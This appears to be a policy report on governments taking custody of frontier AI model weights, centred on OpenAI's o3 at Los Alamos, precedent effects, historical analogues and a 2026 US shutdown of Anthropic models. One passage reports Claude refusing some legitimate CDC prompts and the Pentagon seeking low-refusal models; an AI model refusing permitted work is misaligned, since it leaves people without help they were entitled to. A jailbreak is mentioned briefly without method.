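Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox that demand for the model was huge from the start and that scientists came to rely on it sooner than he had expected. His account is believable, but little else supports it. The laboratory has announced no usage figures and no result that it credits to o3, and the discoveries it lists for Venado come from the machine's first year. Grider's remark is also stronger evidence that the model is useful than that the laboratory benefits from holding it. Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT, and they would probably have been just as keen on a copy in an isolated cloud.

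Such a cloud would be enough for most secret data, and the Pentagon was already using Claude that way by early 2025. Finding a cloud that is cleared for the work is harder. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) identifies accreditation as the bottleneck. The hardware has to sit in an approved facility, off the public internet, with cleared staff to run it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Leidos, a defense contractor, announced in July 2026 that they would build such a service for intelligence and defense agencies, but they hadn't yet signed definitive agreements.

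Los Alamos already had an approved building, a supercomputer suited to AI and staff cleared to handle nuclear secrets. It went from agreement to classified service in about seven months. For a customer with all three, taking delivery of the weights may well be the quickest way to get a frontier model. Few customers have them, though, and the speed advantage shrinks as cloud companies get more sites approved.

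A government that holds a copy also has to supply a computer to run it, whereas hosted access spreads the hardware over many customers. Venado's move to a classified network cut off a number of unclassified research projects, which according to Vox is a big reason for building the two new machines. Some of the laboratory's nuclear data is so sensitive that it stays on physical media, off any accessible network, so the model can't reach it even with the weights in the same building.

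Officials elsewhere in government complain about their AI tools, but one of these complaints concerns the software around the model, which owning the weights would not fix. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished what took four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and said that it had no interface for other programs to call the models, no access to email and no way to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The War Department had said in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the official may have meant more capable ones.

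Security approval is also slow. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to launch on GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It launched on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A model on the Pentagon's own servers would presumably need much the same tests.

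### Continuity

A government that holds the weights can keep using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt, loses interest or falls out with the government. It can also keep one version unchanged for years, whereas hosting companies retire old models. This could matter a lot to a weapons laboratory that needs to repeat an analysis exactly.

An isolated cloud already gives an agency much of the same protection against the developer, since Anthropic had no way to switch off the Pentagon's Claude. But the agency still depends on the cloud company, which could withdraw its service or suffer an outage. With a delivery of the weights, the agency depends on its own technicians instead.

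The customer caused the biggest disruption so far. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had offered a smooth transition to another provider, and soon afterwards it promised to keep supplying its models to the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the company to continue its services for up to six months. More than six months later, the transition was only about 90% complete. The delay shows how hard it is to replace a model once other software depends on it. But a copy on the Pentagon's own machines wouldn't have saved the Pentagon this work, because it had decided to stop using the model.

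The risk of losing a connection is a better reason to want a local copy, because a ship or field headquarters can't use an isolated cloud it can't reach. CoreWeave and Leidos say they want to connect their central cloud to "disconnected, forward-deployed units", which will need a model they can run locally while disconnected. However, a field unit has room for little hardware, so it would probably run a small model, and open-weight developers already release those for free. Los Alamos isn't an example of this benefit, because scientists at Livermore and Sandia need a working connection to use Venado.

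### The vendor's veto

Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it, according to an undisputed account in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Holding the weights seems like an obvious way to prevent a vendor from having that veto.

Whether holding the weights frees a government from the vendor's veto depends on what the veto consists of. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were only contractual promises, and a licence to hold the weights can contain the same ones. OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories came with a review of use cases, so the laboratories received the weights but also accepted OpenAI's involvement in how they used them. Moving from level 3 to level 4 makes a breach of contract easier to hide, but it doesn't cancel the contract.

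The main gain from holding readable weights is the ability to retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Refusals can hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

The Pentagon has also asked for fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this a few hours later. In either case, the Pentagon was asking the developer to change the model. It would be strange to negotiate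 over this if the Pentagon already had a copy it was free to retrain, so the request fits with the other evidence that OpenAI's models reach the military as a hosted service.

So delivery can free a government from a vendor's veto, but only if the weights are readable, the licence permits retraining (or the government ignores the licence), and the agency has people who can retrain the model without making it worse. Open-weight models meet the first condition by definition and usually meet the second.

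### Training on secret data

A model trained on classified test results might be more useful to a weapons designer than one trained only on public internet data. That training requires the weights and the classified data to be in the same place, and a government would rather not send the data to the developer.

In its August 2026 factsheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory proposes to use its "unique weapons testing data" to build "frontier-class AI models". But the lab is asking for money for future work, and the factsheet doesn't mention retraining o3. Vox calls the old test results "training data for artificial intelligence", which could mean retraining o3, building separate models or giving o3 documents to read, which wouldn't change its weights.

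Los Alamos National Laboratory has built specialised models without any vendor's weights. Before Venado moved, one of the laboratory's teams used the machine to train a model with up to 3 billion weights to predict how materials break. The laboratory reported that the model worked across five materials, including tungsten, steel and an explosive. It is hundreds of times smaller than a model with a trillion weights, but it only had to do one task. For many scientific problems, a small model that the laboratory owns outright may be more useful than a retrained chatbot.

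Governments can also get a tuned frontier model without taking delivery of the weights. CoreWeave and Leidos plan to offer both training and use of models inside their classified cloud, which could put the customer's secrets and the developer's weights together on a contractor's machines. The contracts The Intercept described let the companies receive sensitive material, such as test datasets and briefings on military missions, so that they can improve the models themselves. Delivery adds the most where the government won't show its data even to a cleared contractor's cloud staff, and nuclear weapons data is the obvious candidate.

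Tuning would also make it harder for a developer to get its model back. If Los Alamos trained o3 on weapons data, anyone who questioned the model might be able to extract some of that data, so the government would presumably classify the new weights, and OpenAI could hardly ask for them back. A licence that requires the customer to return the model at the end of the term would have to exempt retrained versions or accept that the customer will destroy them instead.

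### Is a state that holds the weights safest?

Grogan makes the most general argument for possession. In March 2026, less than two weeks after the government's break with Anthropic, he argued that open-weight models give a state the most control over the AI it uses, even though they look the least controlled. A vendor can change its policies, run out of money or lack staff with the right clearances, but a government with its own copy of the model is not exposed to these risks.

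This argument against ordinary hosted access is hard to fault. It is weaker against an isolated cloud, where the developer may already be unable to withdraw the model. It also applies only partly to a closed model like o3, because OpenAI can attach conditions to a licence, whereas the developer of a published model has much less to bargain with once the weights are public.

Updates are a bigger difficulty. No one can remove o3 from Los Alamos by changing a setting, but the laboratory depends on OpenAI to supply a successor. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August 2026 government employees with ordinary hosted access could use GPT-5.6. If Venado still runs o3, the scientists who use it have an older model than officials using ChatGPT for unclassified work. The gap is smaller when a laboratory's own copy is compared with classified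 hosting, which is also delayed because each new version needs approval. Still, a cloud company can install one approved update for many agencies, while a laboratory with its own copy has to wait for the next courier.

Grogan answers that open models have caught up, so a state can get its updates from public releases and needs no vendor. His best example compares DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1 came out and had already announced o3. R1 therefore looks a few months behind, which is roughly the lag the International AI Safety Report gave for open models at the end of 2025. Grogan also notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China. An American weapons laboratory is unlikely to want those, however good they are, so it probably faces a wider gap than the one between open and closed models in general.

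A lag of several months matters more for some jobs than others. A physicist studying plutonium, which ages over decades, can probably work with last year's model, but someone defending a network against attackers who use the newest models may not be able to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August 2026 that the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive settings, even after it had called the company a supply-chain risk. The government could have avoided relying on Anthropic by using an older copy or an open model, if either had been good enough.

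The Pentagon's leadership seems to have drawn a different lesson than Grogan did. Michael told reporters that the mistake had been to rely on a single model, which might have fallen behind, and that the first priority was to have several, because the best model changes every month or even every week. Having several suppliers doesn't guarantee access to any one of them, but it guards against both a vendor's refusal and an aging model, while a copy on a government server guards only against refusal.

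A government could do both by renting the newest models and keeping an older one in reserve. The reserve could be an open-weight model. Los Alamos gained a lead in capability by getting o3 instead of the best open-weight model it was willing to use, but that lead started to shrink on the day of delivery. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, the laboratory could probably have downloaded a model about as good as o3 by the spring of 2026, though perhaps not from an American developer.

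## How could one delivery lead to others?

People who worry about precedent predict that OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos will make later deliveries more likely, including some unwise ones, even though it doesn't oblige OpenAI or anyone else to give another customer a copy. Judging that prediction requires asking how the first delivery could influence the people who decide on the next, and how anyone could tell that it had.

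### A prediction about other people's decisions

Frederick Schauer, a scholar of free-speech law, introduced the usual terms for this kind of argument in *Slippery Slopes* (1985). He called the decision at hand the "instant case" and the feared later decision the "danger case". The philosopher David Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* that someone who makes a slope argument in Schauer's sense accepts the instant case in itself, but claims that it makes a separate, objectionable case more likely. A critic who thinks a weapons laboratory should never have received o3 objects to the delivery itself, and so isn't making a slope argument. Mayo adds that a slope argument needs intermediate cases, since without them it describes a cliff. For weights, the steps might run from Los Alamos to other US government sites, then to an allied government's laboratory,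 a national cloud service and finally a bank.

Schauer thought many slippery slope arguments were "widely exaggerated", as quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. The blog's example is the federal power to tax, which in theory would let the US government take everyone's entire income. That power doesn't lead to a 100% tax, because no government has a reason to impose one. AI developers do have a reason to keep delivering weights, since some customers would pay well for them, so the fear that one delivery will lead to others can't be dismissed as quickly.

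The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), counts as a slippery slope any case in which one decision materially raises the chance that other people will make a second, worse one. When people answer a slope argument by pointing to a clear difference between the two cases, Volokh replies that we should ask whether later decision-makers will draw the line there, not whether they could. A nuclear weapons laboratory is clearly different from a bank, and OpenAI's managers may have seen Los Alamos as a unique exception. But the next decision may fall to their successors, a rival's sales team or an official in another country, who may see it differently.

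In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related point they call the automaton objection. Applied to deliveries, the objection is that people can refuse a later delivery if it would be a mistake, so it seems odd to assume that they won't. They can refuse, but the first delivery may have changed the consequences of refusing or what they think of the idea.

Volokh recommends examining each possible mechanism separately, since a slippery slope may sound plausible as a metaphor even if no mechanism supports it. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Both would make confiscation easier to carry out without changing anyone's opinion of it. For weights, there are at least five mechanisms to consider.

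### How the first delivery might matter

One delivery can make the next cheaper for the developer. Before its first delivery, a developer has to package the model to run on machines that the developer doesn't manage, plan how to move the file, write a licence and help the customer get the system approved for secret data. It can reuse some of this work for later customers. If the first customer pays for the work, the developer can accept a lower offer from the next.

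Volokh illustrates the effect with an imaginary vote on street cameras. Suppose 60% of voters like the idea of cameras with face recognition, 20% want cameras only without it, and 20% want no cameras at all. Suppose also that 30% of each of the first two groups think the cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition then gets 42% of the vote and fails, while one for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, the objection to their cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether it is a good idea.

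The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let F be the one-off cost of preparing to deliver weights, V the cost of each installation, and R the developer's estimate of what it could lose through theft, misuse or lost business if someone else holds a copy. The first customer has to offer more than F + V + R, but later customers only have to offer more than V + R. The first delivery therefore makes a difference only for customers whose offers fall between those two amounts. If, for illustration, F is $20 million, V is $5 million and R is $200 million, the first customer has to offer more than $225 million and later ones more than $205 million. A customer offering $210 million gets a copy only if another customer has already paid for the preparation. A customer offering $100 million gets nothing in either case, and one offering $300 million could have been the first.

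So if developers mainly fear theft or lost business, saving on preparation won't change many decisions. A change in R could matter more. Volokh points out that a successful trial can convince people that a larger program would also go well, while a failed one makes them more doubtful. A few years without a known incident at Los Alamos might reassure OpenAI's executives about the next customer, but it shouldn't reassure them much, because a thief can copy weights without leaving a trace. A known leak from the laboratory would probably stop new deliveries for some time.

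Much of the preparation for one delivery can't be reused for another. Officials approve a particular system at a particular site, and a bank has different regulators. Los Alamos already had a supercomputer, a guarded building and staff with security clearances, so OpenAI didn't have to develop a product that an ordinary customer could install. Google developed such a product for Gemini at its own expense. The work at Los Alamos probably helps other Energy Department laboratories with similar Nvidia machines the most, and helps almost everyone else only a little.

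**A delivery shows that the developer can deliver weights.** A developer that has never done so can tell a customer that it has no way to, which is convenient because it doesn't suggest that the developer distrusts the customer. After a delivery, the developer has to explain why it won't do the same for another customer.

The delivery probably makes little difference in sales negotiations, because a developer can still reasonably refuse on grounds of security, price or a shortage of engineers. The claim that local copies were impractical was also weak by May 2025, when cloud companies had long held copies of closed models and Google had announced Gemini for customers' own data centres. The delivery may matter more inside a government, where an official who wants a local copy has to persuade cautious colleagues that it is practical and can now point to a working example.

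Customers may claim equal treatment and ask why they can't have what Los Alamos got. Volokh gives the example of Dutch courts, which first declined to punish doctors who had helped terminally ill patients to die. The courts later extended this to patients who were suffering unbearably but weren't terminally ill, and by 1994 to patients whose suffering was mental. They reasoned that the suffering had to be unbearable and irreversible, but that its source didn't matter. The reason for the first exception also covered cases the first judges hadn't been asked about.

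How far an exception spreads therefore depends on why people think it was made. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a Volokh Conspiracy excerpt from Volokh's article, argues that a law changes people's attitudes through what they think justifies it. If Los Alamos received o3 because it designs American nuclear weapons, only a few other places have a similar claim. If the reason was its security-cleared staff and guarded buildings, defense contractors and allied ministries could make the same case. If the reason was that its data can't leave the site, many banks and hospitals could too. OpenAI and the laboratory have emphasised national security, which suggests a narrow exception. But the best practical argument for the delivery is that the data can't leave the site, and that is also the easiest argument for other customers to use.

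The biggest obstacle to one delivery leading to others is the difference between customers such as a nuclear laboratory and a bank. The laboratory belongs to the state, and its staff hold security clearances and can go to prison for leaking. Volokh's examples also come mostly from courts and legislatures, where people expect officials to treat like cases alike and to give reasons. A company can turn down a bank without giving reasons, and normally no judge will review the decision.

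Equal treatment is a much better argument for giving weights to Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory than to a British bank. The laboratory resembles Los Alamos in its work and its security, but the bank resembles the laboratory mainly in being British. Because these resemblances are of different kinds, linking them does little to make the bank resemble Los Alamos. Rizzo and Whitman observe that an orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because they share a shape, but an orange isn't like a cigar.

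A first exception could lead a developer to make some further deliveries, because exceptions for trusted customers are awkward to administer. A developer that delivers to one allied ministry but not another implies that the second is less competent or less reliable. Volokh argues that officials who dislike making such judgments may replace a narrow exception with a broader rule. For a developer, that rule might be a published list of security requirements that any customer with enough money can try to meet.

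**Competition.** A customer can get the weights without arguing about fairness if it finds a developer willing to hand them over. Once one developer offers a copy, its rivals have to match the offer or risk losing the contract. The Pentagon has already shown that it will take its business elsewhere when a developer refuses its terms, although its dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not custody of the weights.

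Competition can lead a rival to deliver weights only if the customer wants a copy badly enough to choose a developer on that basis. The rival must also have a good enough model and expect the contract to be worth more than the control it gives up. OpenAI and Los Alamos haven't published a price, so other developers can't easily tell whether such deals are worth matching. Competition can also produce deliveries without a precedent, as it did with Mistral and Cohere. The Los Alamos delivery therefore makes others more likely through competition only if it showed rivals a market they hadn't noticed or gave OpenAI an advantage they felt they had to answer.

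One delivery could make others seem normal, because people often treat the fact that something is already done as evidence that it is acceptable. Volokh calls this habit the "is-ought heuristic". In 2001, Americans argued about whether the government should be able to track internet use. Much of the debate was about how closely this resembled recording the numbers dialled from a telephone, which the Supreme Court had held in 1979 did not violate the Constitution. Few people asked whether recording the numbers was right. Volokh also cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them.

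Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm view, find the subject complicated and trust whoever made the earlier decision. An official in an allied ministry fits this description fairly well, since they may know little about protecting weights and may assume that an American nuclear laboratory checked the security. Many employees of AI developers are less likely to be swayed this way, because they have thought about the risks and have strong opinions. But staff change over time, and someone who joins after the fifth delivery may never learn that the first was controversial.

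Each further delivery is also likely to get less attention. Volokh notes that journalists prefer a new development to the sixth or seventh step in a series, and that busy people tend to ignore small changes. Vox sent a reporter to Los Alamos, but a similar delivery to a tenth laboratory might get only a paragraph in a trade newsletter. Secrecy, however, keeps outsiders who care about the details from getting used to readable weights at Los Alamos, because they don't know whether the weights there are readable.

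### How to tell a precedent from a coincidence

A later delivery is a precedent effect only if it would not have happened without the earlier one. If it would have happened anyway, but later, the earlier delivery only brought it forward. The order of two deliveries doesn't show that the first caused the second. Since May 2025, models have become much more useful, more organisations have bought hardware that can run them, and open-weight models have given customers a better alternative to renting. These changes could have led to more deliveries even if OpenAI had turned Los Alamos down.

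Volokh wanted to include case studies of real slippery slopes in his article, but decided that they might be "more controversial than persuasive". He writes that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway. Deliveries of weights should be somewhat easier to trace than changes in public opinion, because each one involves few people and is recorded in a contract.

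| Observation | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's request or contract cites Los Alamos | The delivery influenced what the customer asked for | Buyers cite whatever helps them and might have asked anyway |
| A new installation reuses software, licence terms or security documents from Los Alamos | The first delivery made this one cheaper | The customer might have paid the full cost |
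| A developer refuses a customer, then agrees after another delivery at a similar price | The delivery changed the developer's mind | The developer may have new managers or need the money |
| A developer's internal documents give a rival's delivery as a reason | Competition spread the practice | Staff may use the rival to justify something they already wanted |
| Deliveries spread first to organisations with close ties to Los Alamos | Costs fell, or claims of equal treatment worked | Similar organisations have similar needs |

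A reversal would be the most persuasive of these, especially if internal documents explained it. A citation alone would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the precedent was raised in negotiations but not that it affected them. If customers keep citing Los Alamos and developers keep refusing them, that would be evidence against a strong effect. So would a run of deliveries that developers had planned before May 2025, as Google had with Gemini.

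The absence of later deliveries would be harder to interpret. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a slippery slope argument can prevent the slide it predicts if enough people believe it. Suppose OpenAI turned down an allied government because it feared what a second delivery would lead to. An outside observer would see only one delivery and might conclude that it had never been likely to lead to others.

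There has been little time for evidence that one delivery leads to others to appear, and much of it would be secret. Older technologies have longer records. Microsoft let governments read the source code of Windows, the partners in the F-35 fighter program asked for the aircraft's source code, and Amazon built an isolated cloud for U.S. intelligence agencies. These well-known cases were chosen because they resemble the Los Alamos delivery, so they can't show how often one exception leads to more. They also all involve less control than a delivery of weights would give. A government that reads source code on a supplier's terms can't necessarily change the product or build its own version, and one that rents an isolated cloud doesn't control the machines.

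### Governments and the Windows source code

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. In January 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced that it would let national governments examine the Windows source code for free through its Government Security Program. NATO and Atlas, a body authorised by a Russian government communications agency, had already signed. Governments wanted to check the software for security flaws. The head of Atlas said that the lack of source code had made the Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft's products.

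Microsoft also faced competition from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. According to *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (Bekker, 2003), Microsoft's offer extended to about a third of the world's governments, and many observers saw it as an attempt to slow the spread of open-source software. Britain signed on January 31, in what Microsoft (2003) called the first such agreement with all the appropriate agencies of a national government.

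The number of signatories grew from two to about 30 by September 2004, including China, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004). The first signatures probably didn't cause this growth, because Microsoft was already in talks with more than 20 countries on the day it announced the program. If all of them signed, they and the first two account for most of the 30. Microsoft had designed the offer for many governments from the start and mainly excluded those under US trade embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). So China may well have signed even if NATO had not.

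There is better evidence that each step made the next one easier. Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) describes the program as a "modest extension" of a licence that already let government organisations review Windows code. Microsoft had built an online tool for viewing the code, and in 2004 it added the code for Office, with Britain again among the first to take part. According to Microsoft, the program now also covers SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server. Microsoft might have added these products without the earlier versions of the program, but it would have had to build the tool first.

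The number of governments and products covered grew much more than the depth of access. In 2003, officials had to travel to Microsoft's campus to see the most sensitive parts of the code. More than twenty years later, the online portal is still read-only. A supplier can evidently show more products to more customers for a long time without giving up control of its code.

Some businesses were already part of Microsoft's source-sharing when it announced its government program in 2003, so they weren't following governments. Microsoft said in the announcement that it had started a broader source-sharing initiative in 2001, building on "long-standing efforts" to make Windows code more transparent to trusted partners and customers.

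### The F-35 partners and their source code

All eight countries that helped the United States pay for the development of the F-35 fighter asked for its source code, according to the Reuters story *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. They were Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. A country with the code could maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American help. Britain pressed hardest and threatened to drop its plan to buy up to 138 jets. Britain and the United States had reportedly reached an agreement by August 2006, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*.

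But in November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who ran the program's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the code. The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009) noted that the software ran to eight million lines. The United States would instead set up a facility, most probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to reprogram the aircraft and distribute upgrades.

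*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) treats this as reopening a dispute that the president and prime minister had settled in 2006. But the British defence ministry said that it had the data it needed so far and expected to keep getting it, as the two countries had agreed in 2006. Britain may therefore have settled for enough data to operate the aircraft independently, without a firm promise of the code.

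Israel, which was not one of the eight partners, had also threatened not to buy the F-35 without the source code, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009). *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) reported that the ban applied to Israel too, but Israel later negotiated better terms than the partners had. Its F-35I carries Israeli electronic-warfare equipment and Israeli command and communications software that works alongside the American system. In 2020 Israel also received an F-35 built for testing its own equipment and weapons. The United States let Israel add these systems to the aircraft but, as far as is publicly known, never gave it the core source code.

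Israel's terms have remained an exception for more than a decade. None of the eight full partners in the aircraft's development is known to have obtained Israel's freedom to install its own systems, even though Israel was not a full partner. The partners got smaller concessions. Britain and Australia share a laboratory at Eglin where their own staff prepare the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats, and Norway and Italy share another.

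The demand for equal treatment seems to have made the United States firmer in its refusal. Giving the code to Britain would have made it harder to refuse seven other countries that had also paid. Schreiber's answer, "that includes everybody", meant the United States did not have to rank its allies. Volokh calls the general problem the "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a decision they might have liked on its own because they fear what it would lead to.

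A refusal can also set a precedent. Moore and colleagues wrote that other countries would probably look at how Britain, generally regarded as America's closest ally, was treated and wonder what they could expect. An AI developer that refuses weights to one close partner could cite that refusal when any customer with weaker ties asks for them.

The United States was in a much better position to refuse than an AI developer is, because the F-35 was the only stealth fighter of its kind that these countries could buy. StrategyPage expected Britain and Israel to buy the aircraft anyway, and both did. A government that can't get weights from OpenAI can ask a rival developer or download an open-weight model. We also can't tell from this case whether private customers would have followed, since no company could buy an F-35 for its own use.

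### Amazon's cloud for intelligence agencies

In 2013 the CIA gave AWS a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years to build a private cloud for American intelligence agencies. IBM, which had also bid, challenged the award, but a federal judge ruled for Amazon that October. The cloud opened in 2014 and served all 17 US intelligence agencies. It was cut off from the public internet, but AWS still ran it, so it was level 3 and not a delivery in the sense used for weights.

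The arrangement spread within the United States. In 2017 AWS opened a separate region for data classified as secret, which more agencies could use. In 2020 the CIA chose Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle alongside AWS for the successor to the original contract. The first contract had shown that a commercial cloud could meet the agencies' security requirements, and it had created a market that rivals wanted to enter. But IBM had also bid for the work in 2013, so if the CIA had rejected Amazon, it might have had a similar cloud from IBM.

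Britain followed eight years after the first contract. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had arranged for AWS to host secret material for it and for the domestic and foreign intelligence services, MI5 and MI6. The data would stay in Britain. Industry experts quoted by the newspaper valued the deal at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. In July 2024 Australia announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on a top-secret cloud, which a local AWS subsidiary would build.

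Of the three histories, this one has the best evidence of a precedent effect between governments. In December 2023 Andrew Shearer, the head of Australia's Office of National Intelligence, said that the planned cloud should work with similar ones in the United States and Britain. This is close to a customer citing the earlier cases. The three countries share much of their intelligence, so each had more reason to buy a compatible system once the others had one. Cheaper preparation and official reassurance probably also helped, since AWS could show the British and Australian agencies a system that the CIA had used for years.

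Without the CIA's contract, Britain and Australia would very likely still have moved secret data to a cloud, because they too had growing amounts of data to search. But they might have chosen another company, built the system themselves or waited longer, so the precedent probably affected the supplier and the timing more than the decision to use a cloud. It is less clear that compatibility would spread model weights in the same way, because allied agencies can exchange reports without running the same model. However, weapons laboratories that wanted to share a retrained version would need the same original model.

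The only companies that got access to the classified clouds were contractors doing government work. AWS did begin to offer other companies more separation, including through Outposts, racks of AWS equipment that customers could install in their own buildings, which it announced in 2018. No public evidence connects Outposts with the CIA's contract. A simpler explanation is that Microsoft had begun selling a similar product the year before and many companies wanted some of their computing nearby. Outposts customers also got less than they would with a delivery of weights, because AWS still owned the racks and managed them remotely.

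## Are allies, sovereign clouds and large companies asking for weights?

If the Los Alamos delivery changed what customers want, some should have asked a developer for a copy of a closed model by now. Governments and companies have asked for more control over AI since May 2025, but most wanted something short of a copy. A customer that asks for access wants an account that keeps working. A customer that asks for local hosting wants the model to run inside its own country, perhaps on machines that an American cloud company owns and operates. Only a customer that asks for the weights is asking to take custody of a copy. People use "sovereign AI" for all of these, and for building a model at home, so a government can announce a sovereign AI deal without anyone having discussed the weights.

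### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, its new public flagship, had been released three days earlier. Mythos 5, the stronger cybersecurity model behind it, was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

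The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. On June 30 the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for both models in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. The department can still withdraw access at its discretion,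 according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

Allied governments first tried to regain hosted access, or to get a say in who has it. Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions from the controls, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Washington reportedly intended to turn Britain down, and discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the EU without committing to one. After the controls ended, the European Commission told reporters that it wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about using Mythos through Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organisations access to the model so that they can find flaws in their software. The Commission added that it had a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be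 included in the process of controlling such technology.

Two days after the order, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the administration asking it to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. They didn't ask for their own copies of the weights, which nobody could take away.

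For the longer term, European politicians mostly called for European models. Nolan (2026) collected reactions from several countries in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The Dutch member Bart Groothuis, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called for European models and open-weight ones. In Britain, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a group of companies including the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

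France's official advisers on AI considered local hosting and judged it inadequate. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argued that putting data and computing power on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington, but wouldn't stop the United States from cutting off American services. The council wanted European governments to buy European technology and to set aside part of their publicly funded computing power for frontier research. It didn't propose asking American developers for copies of their models.

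### Would a local copy have helped?

Nobody in this argument publicly asked for the weights, even though a model on a government's own disconnected machine is the one kind that a foreign company can't switch off. Governments may have asked in private, or assumed that they would be refused. A local copy would also have helped them little in June 2026. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for any developer to package it, deliver it to Paris and get it through security approval. A French ministry with its own copy of an older Claude model would have been in much the same position as one with an ordinary account, because the older hosted models stayed online.

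A copy would be more useful if a broader cut-off covered every model from every American company. That would be a far more serious break between allies, and a government preparing for it can instead download an open-weight model or license one from Mistral to run itself. Shamir (2026), an analyst at RAND Europe, judged in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that most European users could manage without Fable 5, because GPT-5.5 was comparable and still available, and open models were only months behind. Shamir made an exception for some kinds of cyberdefence, where the newest model matters most. A local copy is least useful for that work because it falls behind newer models.

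The shutdown also gave allies a reason to doubt that an American developer could deliver weights even if it wanted to. Shamir recommended that Europe host more of the developers' computing power, so that cutting Europe off would cost American companies more. A reader replied that the order had applied to foreigners working inside American laboratories, so access depended on which government the company answered to, not on where its servers were. This objection applies even more to delivering weights. A government that can forbid a German from logging in to Fable 5 can presumably forbid Anthropic from sending the weights to Germany, though it would have trouble recalling a copy already there. So the shutdown may have increased demand for local copies while making developers and their lawyers less willing to supply them.

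### An older fear

Governments were worrying about losing access to foreign models well before OpenAI's weights were delivered to Los Alamos. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) listed government-backed language models in seven countries, including Sweden and Taiwan. The documents for Japan's model, Fugaku-LLM, gave independence from foreign technology as a goal. Australia's national science agency warned that the country might need its own models if foreign ones became too expensive, changed abruptly or stopped being available. Chavez, who has held policy jobs at Google and Microsoft, published the paper in November 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratory.

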